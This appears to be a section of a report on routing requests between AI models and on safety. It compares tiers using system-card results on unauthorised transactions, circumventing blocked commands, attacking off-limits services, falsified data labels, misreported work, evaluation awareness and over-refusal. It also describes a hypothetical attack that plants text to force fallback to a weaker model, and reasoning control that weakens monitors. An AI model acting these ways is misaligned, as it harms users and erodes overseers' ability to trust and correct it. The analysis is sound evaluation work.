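### Moving distressed users to a safer model

The safety switching that OpenAI kept began as a separate plan. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. In its tests, reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently and had been harder to manipulate.

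By late September, OpenAI was testing the system, which covered more than acute distress. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the switch applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" and lasted for a single message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. The Decoder reported that users had found that some replies came from a stricter model called "gpt-5-chat-safety".

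On 3 October, OpenAI decided to start sending conversations with people in distress to the faster GPT-5 Instant, so that they would get help sooner. The change applied when users had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant and reported that it now did "just as well" as the reasoning model on these conversations. The announcement gave no figures to support this finding of offline equivalence for safety-relevant behaviour.

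OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) followed on 27 October with some outcome data. Replies count as failures if they don't fully meet OpenAI's guidelines. The reductions on hard tests below are calculated from OpenAI's published scores for the old and new versions of GPT-5.

| Type of conversation | Failures on hard tests, old and new | Reduction on hard tests | Estimated reduction in real use |
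|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% and 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% and 3% | 94% | About 80% |

As the tests predicted, OpenAI found a large improvement in real use, but for two of the three types it was smaller than in the tests. Some difference is unsurprising, because OpenAI chose unusually difficult conversations for the tests.

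The figures can't show how much the rerouting helped. OpenAI compared periods before and after it updated the model, redirected conversations and added other safeguards, without a control group. It also trained the model with the same guidelines it used for scoring, so part of the improvement could be a closer fit to the guidelines rather than better help. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. A randomised trial would separate the effects, but it would mean withholding what OpenAI believed was the safer model from some people in crisis. Introducing the rerouting country by country, in random order, would be easier to justify and still provide a comparison.

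These conversations are also rare, which makes them hard to detect. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even a detector that catches all of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of other messages would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. A false alarm does little harm when the switch leads to a more careful model, but more when the switch takes abilities away.

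### Moving risky requests to a less capable model

OpenAI and Anthropic also reroute requests in the opposite direction, to a less capable model, to limit misuse. They do this when a classifier, a small model that screens for dangerous content, flags a possible request for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* warns that such monitoring of GPT-5.3-Codex may affect legitimate security work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, explains that flagged requests go to the older GPT-5.2, and that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from that account. Vaughan also cites dozens of complaints from developers who say the classifier flagged ordinary work. These complaints show that false alarms happen, but not how often. If developers use the models through OpenAI's API, OpenAI may temporarily revoke their access and return an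 error.

Anthropic does much the same with Claude. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its blocked requests could fall back to Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later arrangement in which flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that some legitimate users will get a weaker model, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. If users of Fable 5 or 5.1 turn off automatic switching, Anthropic pauses the conversation after a block. Neither company appears to have published an estimate of how much misuse the switching prevents.

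When an agent is working, text the user never wrote may trigger a switch to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results. An attacker could try to plant text that looks like a request for a cyberattack, so that the agent falls back to an older model that may be easier to manipulate. This attack is hypothetical, but a company can test for it by including such text in a controlled trial.

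Rerouting can also spoil a company's comparison of model tiers, because some results recorded for the frontier model may belong to its substitute. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Codex user noticed that the agent had become slower and felt different, and found in the logs that GPT-5.2 had been answering. In a shadow run or a canary release, the company should record which model produced each reply and report the switched cases separately. A mid-task switch is also a handoff, which can lower the success rate.

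These classifiers look for dangerous requests, so they probably wouldn't react to a refund for a torn jacket, even if the agent then used the supervisor's password. OpenAI's safety monitoring for GPT-6 Astra is more relevant because it looks for agents that may have misunderstood their instructions and can pause the conversation for the user to review. If an agent is about to use the wrong login, pausing is safer than switching models, because the next model would inherit the same password and the same unpaid refund.

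## Safety tests of cheap and frontier models

Developers test each model before release and publish the results in a document called a system card. In these results, the cheap model does worse than the frontier model on some behaviours and better on others, so keeping all risky work on the frontier model is not always safer.

The same tier name can refer to different ranks in different model families. Anthropic's tiers, from lowest to highest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and the Mythos class. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, they are Luna, Terra and Sol. In the GPT-6 family, Luna is still the cheapest, but Sol is in the middle and Astra is at the top.

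In the table below, OpenAI's results come from its card for GPT-6 Astra, which has an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. The results for Haiku 5.5 come from *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), and the audit result comes from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026). Most of these tests are deliberately difficult, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

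| Behaviour | Cheaper model | More expensive model | Which did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing disguised requests for high-risk biology | GPT-6 Luna, 73.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 97.3% | More expensive |
| Refusing disguised requests for cyberattacks | GPT-6 Luna, 87.5% | GPT-6 Sol, 79.8% | Cheaper |
| Refusing malicious computer-use requests | Haiku 5.5, 82.6% | Opus 5.5, lower | Cheaper |
| Resisting prompt injection (Gray Swan benchmark) | Haiku 5.5, less resistant | Opus 5.5, more resistant | More expensive |
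| Conduct in Anthropic's alignment audit | Sonnet 5, lower score | Opus 5, higher score | More expensive |
| Making unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Luna, 33.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 38.0% | Cheaper |
| Trying to get around a blocked command | GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.3% | Cheaper |
| Attacking an off-limits service | GPT-5.6 Luna, 19.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 59.6% | Cheaper |
| Obeying improper instructions on a message board | GPT-6 Luna, 0% | GPT-6 Sol, 11% | Cheaper |

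In the two rows where GPT-6 Luna beat GPT-6 Sol, Astra did about as well as Luna or better. So the newest generation's frontier model usually does well, but a company can't assume that each model is safer than the next cheaper one.

### Requests for help with harm

Haiku 5.5 refused more malicious computer-use requests, including requests for surveillance and unauthorised data collection, than either Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 suggests one reason. In agent tests, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models Anthropic compared, but it also helped most often with legitimate security work and with "dual-use" tasks, which can serve either attack or defence. A model that refused everything would score 100% on malicious requests, so a refusal rate means little without the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests.

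GPT-6 Luna scored 87.5% on cyberattacks in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate. Luna wrongly refused 4.2% of harmless biology questions, compared with 2.2% for Astra.

On the other jailbreak categories, the models ranked in the expected order, with large gaps between them. The high-risk biology prompts succeeded 2.7% of the time against Astra, 14.2% against GPT-6 Sol and 26.2% against Luna. The gaps were much smaller when requests for severe biological harm didn't include a jailbreak, with unsafe reply rates of 0.2% for Astra and Sol and 1.5% for Luna. A company that tests its cheap model only with requests that don't include jailbreaks could therefore miss most of the difference.

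The jailbreak scores also exaggerate progress between generations. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, far fewer than GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI had generated the prompts by attacking its earlier models, so they were bound to work well on those models. The comparison within the GPT-6 family is more convincing because half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had kept out of the newer models' training.

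A model's safety in chat is also a poor guide to its safety when it uses tools. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 gave harmless replies to 99.71% of harmful chat requests. As an agent, it refused only 84.3% of malicious requests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and 82.6% when operating a computer. The requests differed, and the chat test included a near-final version of the safety instructions from Anthropic's own app, so tools may not explain the whole gap.

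An agent might write "I can't issue this refund" and call the refund tool in the same turn. A grader that reads only the message would wrongly count this as a refusal. OpenAI's agent tests score the actions as well as the final response. The shop should do the same and count the forbidden call regardless of the message.

The damage an attacker can do with a model depends on the model's ability as well as how readily it complies. According to Pogorelec, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of a set of multi-stage cyberattack challenges, Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, and a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 completed 3.3%. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards for this test. An attacker who gets past the refusals of Opus 5.5 can therefore get far more help from it than from Haiku 5.5. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, which tests attacks on the kind of software used to confine agents, Astra succeeded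 against 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-6 Sol and Luna each succeeded against one.

The most capable tier is not always the most careful either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, although it refused malicious agent tasks at comparable rates.

### Prompt injection

For a router, resistance to prompt injection may matter more than refusals, because the cheap model often does much of the reading. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) recommends Haiku for live customer support, browser use, and coding work as a subagent beside Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. All three uses can expose it to text from strangers.

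Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in resisting attackers who adapted their methods to it in coding and computer-use tests. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in graphical computer use, where the model operates a computer through its screen. A refund agent that only calls a few fixed tools may be less exposed to attacks than an agent that browses suppliers' websites.

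Benchmarks of this kind often count repeated attempts, since an attacker can plant instructions in fifty product reviews as easily as in one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model that fails 1% of the time on a single attempt has a 14% chance of failing at least once in 15 independent attempts. The single-attempt score also doesn't show how failures are spread across situations. Suppose one model has a 1% failure rate in each of ten situations, while another has a 10% failure rate in one situation and never fails in the rest. Both average 1% on a single attempt. Over 15 attempts, the chance of at least one failure averages 14% for the first model and only 8% for the second, but it reaches 79% in the second model's one bad situation. If that situation is reading customer emails, the shop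 should avoid the second model despite its better average.

Gray Swan also tested OpenAI's models with 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model, which was released within the same year. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna also improved substantially on their predecessors. Mane's probe of inexpensive local models is therefore a poor guide to how a current cheap model will respond to planted instructions.

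Safety also depends on which generation of frontier model a router escalates to. The expensive model in the Switchyard trial was Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that the largest agent-safety gains in its successor, Opus 5, were on prompt injection. A company that keeps an older frontier model in its pool should retest it whenever it adds a newer cheap one, because the older model may now be the less safe of the two.

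### Unauthorised actions

One set of tests in the Astra card resembles the work of a refund agent. OpenAI gave models tasks in realistic email, messaging, sales and project-management software, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking records and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. The models ran once without special instructions and once with a confirmation policy that told them when to stop and ask the user. The figures below are the percentages with a harmful outcome.

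| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 19.7 | 13.5 | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| The same, with the policy | 7.2 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transactions | 33.5 | 24.6 | 38.0 | 6.8 |
| The same, with the policy | 5.3 | 4.6 | 7.4 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 15.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| The same, with the policy | 8.5 | 4.6 | 8.8 | 4.5 |

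Within the GPT-5.6 family, price didn't predict how well a model did. The middle tier, Terra, did best on all three measures, with or without the policy. Luna and Sol had similar scores, and their order on the overall measure reversed when the models received the policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The policy had a much clearer effect than the tier. It cut Luna's unauthorised transactions by 84%, leaving its rate only one percentage point above Astra's. A company that compared Luna and Astra without the policy would see a fivefold difference and might reject the cheap model, even though a page of instructions would remove most of the gap. It is unclear whether this holds for the current cheap models, because OpenAI published no workplace results for GPT-6 Sol or Luna.

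Other tests block the agent from doing something, as the payment system does when it rejects a refund over the login's limit. In one test, a reviewing model blocks a command and tells the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 7.3% of runs and GPT-5.6 Luna in 4.3%, mostly by sending a similar command. GPT-6 Sol and Astra never tried, and GPT-6 Luna tried but never succeeded.

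The test closest to the case of the supervisor's password blocks the model with barriers such as "access denied" errors. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. In a later version of the test, GPT-6 Sol improved only modestly on GPT-5.6 Sol, while Luna improved much more on its predecessor. GPT-6 Sol, the mid-priced model, may therefore be a worse choice than its other scores suggest for work where it will run into permission limits. Most of the test situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without outside controls that would probably stop many of the attempts.

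A weak model can also look safe because it fails to find the opportunity to misbehave. In the test with an off-limits service, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed an easier target nearby, in a service they had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 59.6% of cases and Luna in 19.7%. About nine in ten of Sol's attacks succeeded (53.0% of all cases), compared with about half of Luna's (9.9% of all cases). Luna may have attacked less often because it was more restrained, or because it often failed to see how an attack could work.

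The message board test raises the same problem. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task in which it could find a board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-6 Luna found the board in 76% of runs, and the other models found it in at least 96%. In the runs where they found it, Luna never followed the instructions, and GPT-6 Sol followed them 11% of the time. OpenAI counted only those runs, so Luna's score did not directly benefit from missing the board more often. A model that explores less may still come across fewer such posts in real use, but that would make it safer only until a later version explores more.

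Explicit limits helped the frontier model too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more clearly. A company should write down what an agent may not do before it pays for a more expensive model to infer those limits.

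### Deception and overall alignment scores

Published results on deception are harder to compare across tiers because OpenAI often gives only ratios. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra in the first version of one test, and nearly eight times as often as GPT-6 Sol in the updated version. This suggests GPT-6 Sol may be more honest about its work than the more expensive Astra, although the change to the test could also explain the difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's rate was more than three times GPT-6 Luna's, but that doesn't show how GPT-6 Luna compares with GPT-6 Sol or Astra, because GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol may have had different rates.

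Anthropic's automated audit puts a model through simulated situations, and a grader scores its conduct across many behaviours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model improved on its predecessor but fell short of recent Opus and Mythos models. Opus 5 then beat Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of alignment measures. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the later Mythos model's system card, reports that Mythos 5.1 still scored slightly below Opus 5. Opus, the mid-priced class, was therefore safer than the more expensive Mythos on this measure, and the cheaper Sonnet was the least safe.

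An overall score can hide a particular weakness. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, but also found that it made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 and sometimes answered confidently when it was unsure. A shop that uses Opus 5 to explain its returns policy would care more about these faults than about most of the audit.

Developers also count incidents in different units. Anthropic saw Opus 5 try to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company. OpenAI counted serious flags per task in its Codex simulation. If a "completion" is one model call and a task takes 100 calls, 0.01% per completion could mean up to about 1% of tasks. These figures can't be used to rank the two companies' models, so a router that mixes providers needs a common test.

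### Models that recognise the test

Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's traditional evaluations were easy to tell apart from production traffic. Models also differ in how often they detect that they are being tested, which makes tiers harder to compare. In the Codex simulation, GPT-6 Sol's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 4.76% of tasks, nearly twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol and just over half the rate for Astra.

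Rates are far higher in tests built around a dramatic choice. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum.

Differences in how often models suspect a test could reverse their safety ranking. Suppose a frontier model would misbehave in 3% of real cases of some kind and a cheap model in 2%, but neither misbehaves when it suspects a test. If the frontier model suspects a test in half of the runs, about as often as Astra did at the maximum setting, it will show a rate of 1.5%. If the cheap model suspects a test in 10% of the runs, it will show 1.8%. The test would make the cheap model look more dangerous even though it is safer in use.

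That example assumes the worst case, in which suspicion always stops the misbehaviour. Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on its behaviour. Anthropic could also largely distinguish tests from real use by the model's internal activity, so counting only what a model writes down will miss some awareness.

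A model that suspects it is in a simulation can also look worse than it is. Astra often considered that the hacking environment might be simulated, and sometimes pointed to real mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside projects only when it correctly believed they were fake, the result would be weaker evidence that it would attack real ones. The UK AI Security Institute was still testing this. But models from other developers had wrongly called real surroundings simulated before acting outside their permitted limits, so a model's belief that its surroundings are simulated gives little reassurance that it would behave safely in real ones.

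A company can limit scoring to runs in which no model voiced suspicion of being tested, as OpenAI did for Astra. For GPT-6 Sol, this barely changed the result. It had 37% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol with this filter and 36% fewer on all tasks. The method works only if many runs remain after filtering. At an awareness rate of 50.6%, 500 runs leave about 250, and even if all of those are clean, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The remaining runs may also be unrepresentative, for example because they were the easiest.

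Apollo Research says that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour aren't substantial evidence about its alignment, because of its high awareness and the short time available for testing. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

Cheap models can recognise tests too. In a passage Willison quotes from the 2025 system card for Haiku 4.5, Anthropic says it held back the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because it did not trust them to represent real situations. Haiku had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests. A company comparing models therefore has to measure test awareness in each one, on the same tests, instead of assuming that only the frontier model has it.

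Monitoring a model's reasoning may also work less well for some tiers than for others. OpenAI asked models to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. With reasoning of similar length, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 23.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. The better a model can control its reasoning, the less a monitor can infer from the absence of warning signs. OpenAI did not include Luna, the cheapest tier, in this test.

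### Safeguards that a router can leave behind

A system card usually reports tests of the model by itself, but customers often use the model inside a product with filters, instructions and monitoring. When a router changes the model, it can also drop some of these protections.

With the confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of the workplace tests and GPT-5.6 Luna in 5.3%, so switching to the cheaper model looks harmless if the policy stays in place. Without the policy, Luna's rate was 33.5%. If the router sent Sol's tasks to Luna and left out the policy, the shop would see its agent make more than four times as many unauthorised payments and might blame the cheaper model, even though the missing instructions caused the increase.

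Safety instructions in Anthropic's own app have a similar role. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with them than when called through the API with no instructions. Haiku 5.5's 99.71% also comes from a test with such instructions. When Anthropic tested it through the API without them, it did worse than before in long conversations about weapons. A router normally calls models through an API, so the company running the router has to supply its own instructions. Anthropic also advises developers who use Haiku 5.5 to add their own safeguards.

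Even models from the same developer have different protections. Haiku 5.5 has somewhat lighter cybersecurity safeguards than Anthropic's other recent models and allows more defensive work than Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI monitors all tool use in Astra's public release for signs of misalignment. It says GPT-6 Sol and Luna have the safeguards it described for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Before moving an agent from Astra to the cheaper Luna, a company should find out whether the same monitoring continues, because Luna could behave just as well and still not be monitored.

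Some safeguards depend on a user's history. OpenAI can combine warning signs from several conversations, which helps when no single message reveals an intention to cause harm. If a router sends each request to whichever provider is cheapest that hour, each provider sees only fragments of that history. None of these tests measures how much protection this removes. A company can check by splitting a gradually escalating conversation between its models and seeing whether any safeguard still flags it.

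Routing can also hide which user sent a request. OpenAI lets businesses attach a safety identifier for each end user, so that it can restrict one abusive customer without cutting off everyone else. A router that drops the identifier makes thousands of shoppers look like a single account. The shop should therefore run its safety tests through the router it will use in production, with the same prompts, filters and identifiers, and repeat the tests when it changes provider.

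## Routers that choose a model by expected harm

A cheap model can be safer than a frontier model on some requests and less safe on others, so a company might reduce harm by choosing the safer model for each request. Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent for the home address of whoever sent them a gift. A router could estimate how likely each model is to reveal the address, then choose the model least likely to do so. In general, the router estimates the chance $\hat h_m(x)$ that model $m$ does harm on request $x$ and picks the model with the lowest estimate.

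Two existing systems do something similar. OpenAI reroutes distressed ChatGPT users by topic, without predicting how each model would respond. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) chooses between a small and a large guard model, which check text for harmful content. On one test, a perfect choice between the two guards would have been more accurate than either alone while using the large one for only 5.3% of cases. But SafeRoute chooses the model that checks the text, not the one that writes it. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which presents a platform for testing routers, gives SafeRoute as its example of safety-aware routing, which suggests that little work exists on choosing the answering model by risk.

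### Cost-saving routers and harmful prompts

Interest in routing by expected harm comes partly from a fault in routers built to save money. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (April 2025), Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin gave 50 harmful prompts to three versions of the RouteLLM router, which could choose between GPT-4o and the much weaker Mistral-7B. They also tested two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, which choose between models from a single developer.

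| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the stronger model |
|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language-model classifier | 48% |
| Random choice | 50% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% |

GPT-4o refused all the harmful prompts in plain form, and Mistral helped with all of them. By these figures, a company using the first router would have helped with about 96% of the prompts. Choosing between the two models at random would have reduced that to 50%, and using GPT-4o for everything would have reduced it to zero.

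RouteLLM is trained on people's preferences, and this training doesn't penalise sending a dangerous request to a model that will comply. Kassem and colleagues suspect that the training data leads RouteLLM to send harmful prompts to Mistral, since 45 of 48 harmful prompts that went there closely resembled training examples.

The result is now mostly of historical interest. Mistral-7B had few safeguards, but a current cheap model such as Haiku 5.5 gives harmless replies to nearly all harmful chat requests. Kassem and colleagues report where the Bedrock routers sent the prompts but not how harmful the replies were, so the 10% figure doesn't establish that the Anthropic router was dangerous.

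### Predicting security separately from quality

A later test found that newer routers still handle dangerous requests badly. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 12 open models to 38,869 requests. Some requests were ordinary work, and others tested what they call security, which includes harmful requests, privacy and prompt injection. The models ranked differently on the two kinds. Foundation-Sec-8B, a security model from Cisco, ranked first on security and ninth on ordinary work, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth on ordinary work and ninth on security.

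Their own router, SCRouter, first estimates the probability $w(x)$ that a request is security-sensitive. It then predicts each model's usefulness $U$ and security $S$ separately and combines them as

$$(1-w)\,U + w\,S ,$$

minus a charge for cost. SCRouter also sets a limit on the length of the answer, because the safest reply to a harmful request is often a short refusal. One coding model was most secure with a limit of 120 tokens but needed about 4,000 to do its best ordinary work.

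Zhang and colleagues scored routers on a scale where random choice gets 0 and an oracle gets 100. On security requests from familiar sources, SCRouter scored 72.0 and R2-Router, the best of the older routers overall, scored 39.1. On requests from new sources, SCRouter fell to 47.3 and R2-Router to 0.3, and four other routers scored below zero. SCRouter recognised 99.6% of the familiar security requests but only 74.2% of the new ones, and it treated the ones it missed like ordinary work.

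However, few companies would choose models at random. A simple alternative is to send every request that looks dangerous to Foundation-Sec-8B, and a score measured against random choice doesn't show whether SCRouter beats that rule. The security score also includes some tests that have little to do with harm, such as predicting a person's income correctly.

### One router and two baselines

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares harm-based routers with a single model and finds that the result depends on when the evaluator chooses that model. A fixed-model baseline uses the model that did the least harm on earlier data, while a hindsight baseline uses the one that did the least harm on the test requests, which nobody could know in advance.

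Suppose model A did harm on 10% of last month's requests and model B on 15%, so the company chooses A. This month's requests are of a new kind, and A does harm on 30% of them and B on 20%. The fixed-model baseline scores 30%, because it keeps A. The hindsight baseline scores 20%, because it picks B after seeing the results. A router that scores 25% does less harm than the fixed-model baseline but more than the hindsight baseline.

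Shihab and colleagues had already proved that choosing the best model on the test data biases accuracy comparisons in its favour. Bhatti and Vaddina measured how large this bias is when models are compared on harm. Their main data, from the public benchmark HELM Safety, contain 44 models' replies to 393 requests in seven categories. A reply counts as harmful if either of two AI judges marked it harmful.

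For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict harm from the words of the request. They divided the categories into five groups, trained the router on four and tested it on the fifth, so every test request came from a category absent from its training data. They repeated this with 200 random sets of two, three and five models, and once with all 44. The table gives harmful replies per 1,000 requests.

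| Models available | Hindsight baseline | Router | Fixed-model baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 187 | 223 | 230 |
| 3 | 128 | 181 | 195 |
| 5 | 65 | 139 | 162 |
| 44 | 0 | 82 | 113 |

With two models, the harm rate was about 0.223 for the router, 0.230 for the model chosen beforehand and 0.187 for the model chosen in hindsight. The router therefore produced about 7 fewer harmful replies per 1,000 than the model chosen beforehand and about 36 more than the one chosen in hindsight. With all 44 models, there was always one that did no harm in a given group of requests, so even a perfect router could only tie with the hindsight choice.

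The win over the fixed-model baseline says little in favour of choosing a model for each request. Bhatti and Vaddina's router blends its estimate for the request with the model's average estimate $\bar h_m$:

$$s_m(x) = \lambda\,\hat h_m(x) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar h_m .$$

The router picks the model with the lowest $s_m(x)$. At $\lambda = 1$ it relies entirely on the request, and at $\lambda = 0$ it picks the same model every time. Tuning on the training data gave $\lambda = 0$ in almost every case. In the two-model test, the router used both models for a group of test requests in only 0.5% of cases. About 98% of its average gain came from sometimes finding a better single model than the baseline did. Most of the time it chose the same model as the baseline, so the median difference was zero.

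The router's collapse to one model was a reasonable response to weak predictions, though on quality benchmarks such a collapse is often a fault. The predictions scored 0.651 on new categories, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Bhatti and Vaddina tested artificial predictions of known accuracy, a router relying fully on them needed a score of about 0.79 to match the fixed-model baseline when choosing between two models, or 0.68 when choosing among all 44. The largest text encoder they tried, with 8 billion parameters, reached 0.690.

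Poor predictions did the most damage on the riskiest requests. Where 50% to 70% of the models did harm, the requests that the router moved away from the fixed model saw harm rise by 33 percentage points. When most models do harm, moving a request from a relatively safe model to another will often make things worse.

### New kinds of request

Bhatti and Vaddina then repeated the test with a random split, so the training and test requests came from the same categories. With two models, the hindsight baseline beat the fixed one by 0.003, compared with 0.045 when they held out whole categories. The router did much better than before, beating even the hindsight baseline by 24 harmful replies per 1,000, and its predictions scored 0.856 instead of 0.651. It could now learn which model was weak on which category and recognise the category from the request.

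This improvement is valid if a company's future requests resemble its past ones. A shop that has already seen hundreds of attempts to get other customers' addresses could use them to route the next attempt. But the shop also needs protection against new kinds of requests, and on those the router did little better than using a single model.

Hindsight gains its advantage in two ways. Let $a$ be the model chosen on earlier data, $h_m$ each model's true harm rate on the new requests, and $\hat h_m$ now the rate observed in the test sample. The average advantage is

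$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[h_a] - \min_m h_m}_{\text{choosing the wrong model}} + \underbrace{\min_m h_m - \mathbb{E}\left[\min_m \hat h_m\right]}_{\text{luck in the test sample}} .$$

The first part is extra harm that customers would really suffer because the company relied on old tests, and only the second part is an artifact of scoring. Across all possible pairs of models, the one that looked safer in training was the more harmful one on new categories 21% of the time, and its harm rate was then about 20 points higher. With a random split, this happened 6% of the time, and the difference was about 4 points. The hindsight baseline is therefore an unfair comparison for the router, but it shows how much a company could gain by retesting its models when a new kind of request appears.

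Bhatti and Vaddina also checked the hindsight baseline in Li and colleagues' quality benchmark and found that it gave no advantage with 20 models, even when they held out whole datasets. Hindsight therefore can't explain why many routers struggled to beat a single model on that benchmark.

### Results on other datasets and with other judges

The effect is much smaller on other safety data. Bhatti and Vaddina tested seven datasets, writing down their rules for inclusion and success before calculating the results. A dataset passed if its hindsight advantage was larger on held-out groups than under a random split, with the whole 95% interval for the difference above zero. Three passed. The figures below show harmful replies per 1,000 requests for two models.

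| Dataset | Hindsight advantage, random split | Hindsight advantage, held-out groups | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, main set | 2.6 | 45.4 | Yes |
| SORRY-Bench | 3.6 | 7.6 | Yes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 0.2 | 5.3 | Yes |
| HarmBench | 0.6 | 1.9 | No |
| XSTest, HELM version | 2.2 | 4.4 | No |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 7.4 | 6.4 | No |
| XSTest, human-labelled | 0.5 | 0.3 | No |

HarmBench passed a different test that Bhatti and Vaddina added later. In the other three failures, some models never did any harm, so choosing models in hindsight could gain little. The datasets also share many prompts and models, so they don't amount to seven independent tests.

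Only the main HELM set shows a large effect, and much of that comes from one category, copyright. In a version of the calculation that compared every pair of models, held-out categories raised the hindsight advantage by 41 harmful replies per 1,000. Without the 100 copyright requests, the increase was 11. A company worried about violence or fraud should not assume that a new kind of request will lead to 45 extra harmful replies per 1,000. Bhatti and Vaddina also failed to predict the size of the advantage on AIR-Bench, where they forecast at least 20 per 1,000 and found 5.

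The result also depends on the judge. The two HELM judges agreed on 82.8% of replies. With two models and held-out categories, the hindsight advantage was 0.029 using only the GPT judge's scores and 0.043 using only the Llama judge's. With all 44 models, the figures were 0.012 and 0.092, respectively. New categories increased the advantage under both judges in the tests with two, three and five models, but the judges sometimes rated different models safest. A router that learns from one judge's scores may therefore send requests to a model that the other judge rates as more dangerous.

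For future tests, Bhatti and Vaddina recommend naming the held-out groups in advance, choosing the fixed model on training data only, and reporting the hindsight result separately. For example, the shop could remove every address request from its data, use the rest to choose a fixed model and train a router, and then score both on the address requests. It could repeat this for requests about payments, discounts and so on.

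### Refusals of harmless requests

A router that considers only harm will favour models that refuse too much. In HELM Safety, the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate, ranking 37th of 44 on this measure. Such a model might refuse to tell a customer how to kill moths in a wool coat.

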